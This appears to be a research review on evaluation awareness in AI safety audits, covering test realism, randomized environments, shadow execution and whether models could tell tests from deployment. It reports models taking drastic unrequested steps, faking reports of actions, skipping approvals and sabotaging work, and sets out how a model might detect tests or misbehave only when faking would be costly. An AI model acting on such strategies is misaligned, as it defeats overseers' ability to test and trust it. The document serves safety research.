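More realistic audits can also reveal different failures. In the original audits, GPT-5.5's worst behavior was often a drastic, unrequested step, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. It seldom took such steps in the refined audits, and its score for worrying behavior fell. The scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rose. Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests that the auditor had hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals in long tasks.

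These last failures resemble deployment-only failures more closely than a refusal to shut down does. But the refinement also made the audits longer and the harmful requests subtler, so the results do not show that believing the situation was real changed the models' behavior. The audits also strayed from their assigned scenarios, especially those for GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending the extra computation on more attempts instead of refinement. They let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches in each scenario. The worst attempt contained more worrying behavior than a refined audit did, but even the most realistic attempts had a win rate of 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. They recommend more attempts for finding as much misbehavior as possible in current models, and refinement when testers fear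 that a model is deliberately behaving well for the test.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found that realism can lower the measured rate of misbehavior. The researchers tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave the models an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and the rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

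*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a test in which a model had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The paper attributes much of the sabotage to excessive role-playing and excessive pursuit of the assigned goal.

A developer who saw only the original rate might have overestimated how often the models would sabotage real work. However, a sentence that threatens the model gives it a motive for sabotage as well as a sign that it is being tested, and removing the sentence removes both. The near-zero rate applies to jobs without such a threat.

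A realistic test can also find fewer failures because the agent overlooks the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) combined rewritten scenarios with a filter that rejected implausible actions by the auditor. Claude models then mentioned tests less often (a median relative drop of 47.3%), while most models' rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggested that some had missed opportunities that now came later and among mundane details. A tester should therefore record both whether the agent encountered the opportunity and whether it took it.

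### Whether randomization hides a test or reveals it

One reason to vary a test's environment comes from computer security. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine where the programs can do no harm. Malware authors responded with programs that look for signs of a sandbox and stay harmless if they find any. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with tools could do the same. It can read files left by the test harness, time a service's replies or check facts on the network. The problem arises whenever an agent's behavior depends on signs that differ between testing and use. It does not require malice, and the researchers do not claim that agents are malware.

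They recommend running the same tasks with several versions of the surrounding software, varying the tools, delays and logging, and reporting the worst result. If a payment service replies instantly in every test but not in real use, an instant reply is a reliable sign of a test, and randomizing the delay removes that sign. The worst result matters because an average can hide a problem. If the refund agent pays twice in 5% of runs in one convincing version and never in 19 others, the average rate is only 0.25%.

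Randomization removes only the cues that designers vary. If the same language model writes every customer's messages, its style may give away the test even when the other settings change. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, corrects for a similar effect, because the identity of the model that wrote a transcript can distort the results. Aonzo and colleagues expect an arms race, because malware detected sandboxes by subtler signs as the sandboxes improved.

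The opposing argument is that random combinations produce new cues that the agent is being tested. Vojta argues in *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* that every added detail must agree with every other detail and with what the model already knows, while the model needs to notice only a few oddities. A randomizer that draws each setting independently could, for example, generate an order record in which a coat arrives two days before the customer ordered it.

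The number of possible contradictions grows quickly. Twenty settings form 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of clashing, 85% of runs would contain at least one clash:

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.85.

With five settings, the figure would be about 10%. Vojta adds that a model may have little doubt even when inputs are random. If it roughly estimates a 99.99% probability of real use, the remaining uncertainty will not deter it.

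Kissane and colleagues' study offers a little evidence for both arguments. In one scenario, they examined why the judge had recognized the audits. With real materials, the judge cited an audit being "too clean" much less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of. These environments were richer but not randomized, and on balance they were more realistic.

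Souly and colleagues systematically combined different research goals and activities, and varied whether the research affected the tested model and whether the model worked alone. Models mentioned a test more often for some goals and activities than for others, but with no clear trend. Safety research made models more suspicious than general research did.

Other experiments vary the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tests 37 open models on everyday requests written in benchmark format and benchmark tasks written as everyday requests, to separate recognizing the situation from recognizing the format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context. If so, randomizing the wording and layout would do less to disguise a test from the strongest agents.

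None of these experiments shows whether randomizing a test changes how often agents recognize it, because none compares a fixed test with a randomized version. A direct experiment would run the same tasks with fixed settings, with settings drawn independently, and with settings drawn together from real records, and measure the realism win rate and failure rate in each case. Drawing related settings together should prevent most contradictions between them. A model labeled OpenAI's replays, which keep each real conversation intact, as tests about as rarely as it labeled real use that way.

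### Dangers that exist only in deployment

Even a perfectly consistent simulation differs from deployment, because a tester has to prevent serious harm, whereas a useful agent in deployment has some power to cause it. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. A model that wanted to misbehave could wait for an opportunity that no tester would risk offering. Researchers would have to deploy an untrusted model to measure directly whether it would recognize such an opportunity.

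Aonzo and colleagues propose shadow execution, in which the agent uses realistic interfaces but the harness blocks irreversible actions. As with replayed logs, the simulation has to stay consistent. If the harness blocks a refund and returns a timeout, it must also generate a payment record, a matching account balance, and anything else the agent might check.

Vojta argues that a capable model could exploit this cost by behaving well by default and misbehaving only in situations that would be too expensive to fake. It would not need to find a flaw in the test. A short question about seizing power takes a minute to write, but a company's complete internal data, with unrestricted internet access, would be extremely expensive to fake.

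*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* points out that this strategy only requires the model to be sure occasionally that a situation is real, even if it never recognizes a test. A model might not need even that if it misbehaved at random in 1 of every 10,000 interactions. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in a million real interactions. Unlike a model that misbehaves only when it is sure a situation is real, this one would also misbehave in tests, and about 30,000 of them would catch it with 95% probability.

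### Replies to the argument

*Bounding eval awareness* proposes using people to measure how easily tests can be distinguished from real use. A trusted team of experts would work in both safe test environments and truly dangerous ones, and try to tell them apart. The researchers would also train a classifier on the records of this work, because language models pick up patterns in text that people miss. If both the team and the classifier failed, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold if a model's skill with text also helps it choose what to investigate. A reader of the post objects that a model needs only one unmistakable opportunity among perhaps a billion real uses, which a much smaller number of tests cannot rule out.

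The same proposal includes a reply in favor of randomization. Testers do not have to imitate every kind of deployment if the model cannot know which kinds they chose. A model considering an attack then has to allow that testers may have staged the situation. This argument works only if testers can stage some convincing dangerous situations, and Vojta doubts they can for the situations with the highest stakes.

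Testers could also limit what the agent can see. Vojta warns that doing so only in tests would backfire, because the agent could then recognize real use by its full access. Applying the same limits in deployment avoids this problem but makes the agent less useful.

Vojta considers tests based on real work the most promising response, because testers do not have to invent the environment. Google DeepMind has built such tests from its own alignment research code. In one, described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a model reviews changes to software that detects scheming by models like itself. The researchers planted no weakness because the task already offers an opportunity to sabotage the software. *AutoHoney* automates the approach by generating and varying such opportunities within real production code.

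Tests that reuse real work still contain traces of its original use. In Vojta's example, a researcher submits a grant proposal and later uses it to test whether a model would have given bad advice. The model might notice that the deadline has passed or find the confirmation email.

The argument assumes a model that is capable, strategic and opposed to its developers' aims. AISI found no sabotage in its tests, and Google DeepMind concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, but a model that followed Vojta's strategy successfully would have passed the same tests. A careless agent has no such strategic reason to behave differently in a test. If an agent resends a refund because it overlooks that the first one may have gone through, a simulated payment service can expose the mistake even if the agent knows the service is simulated.
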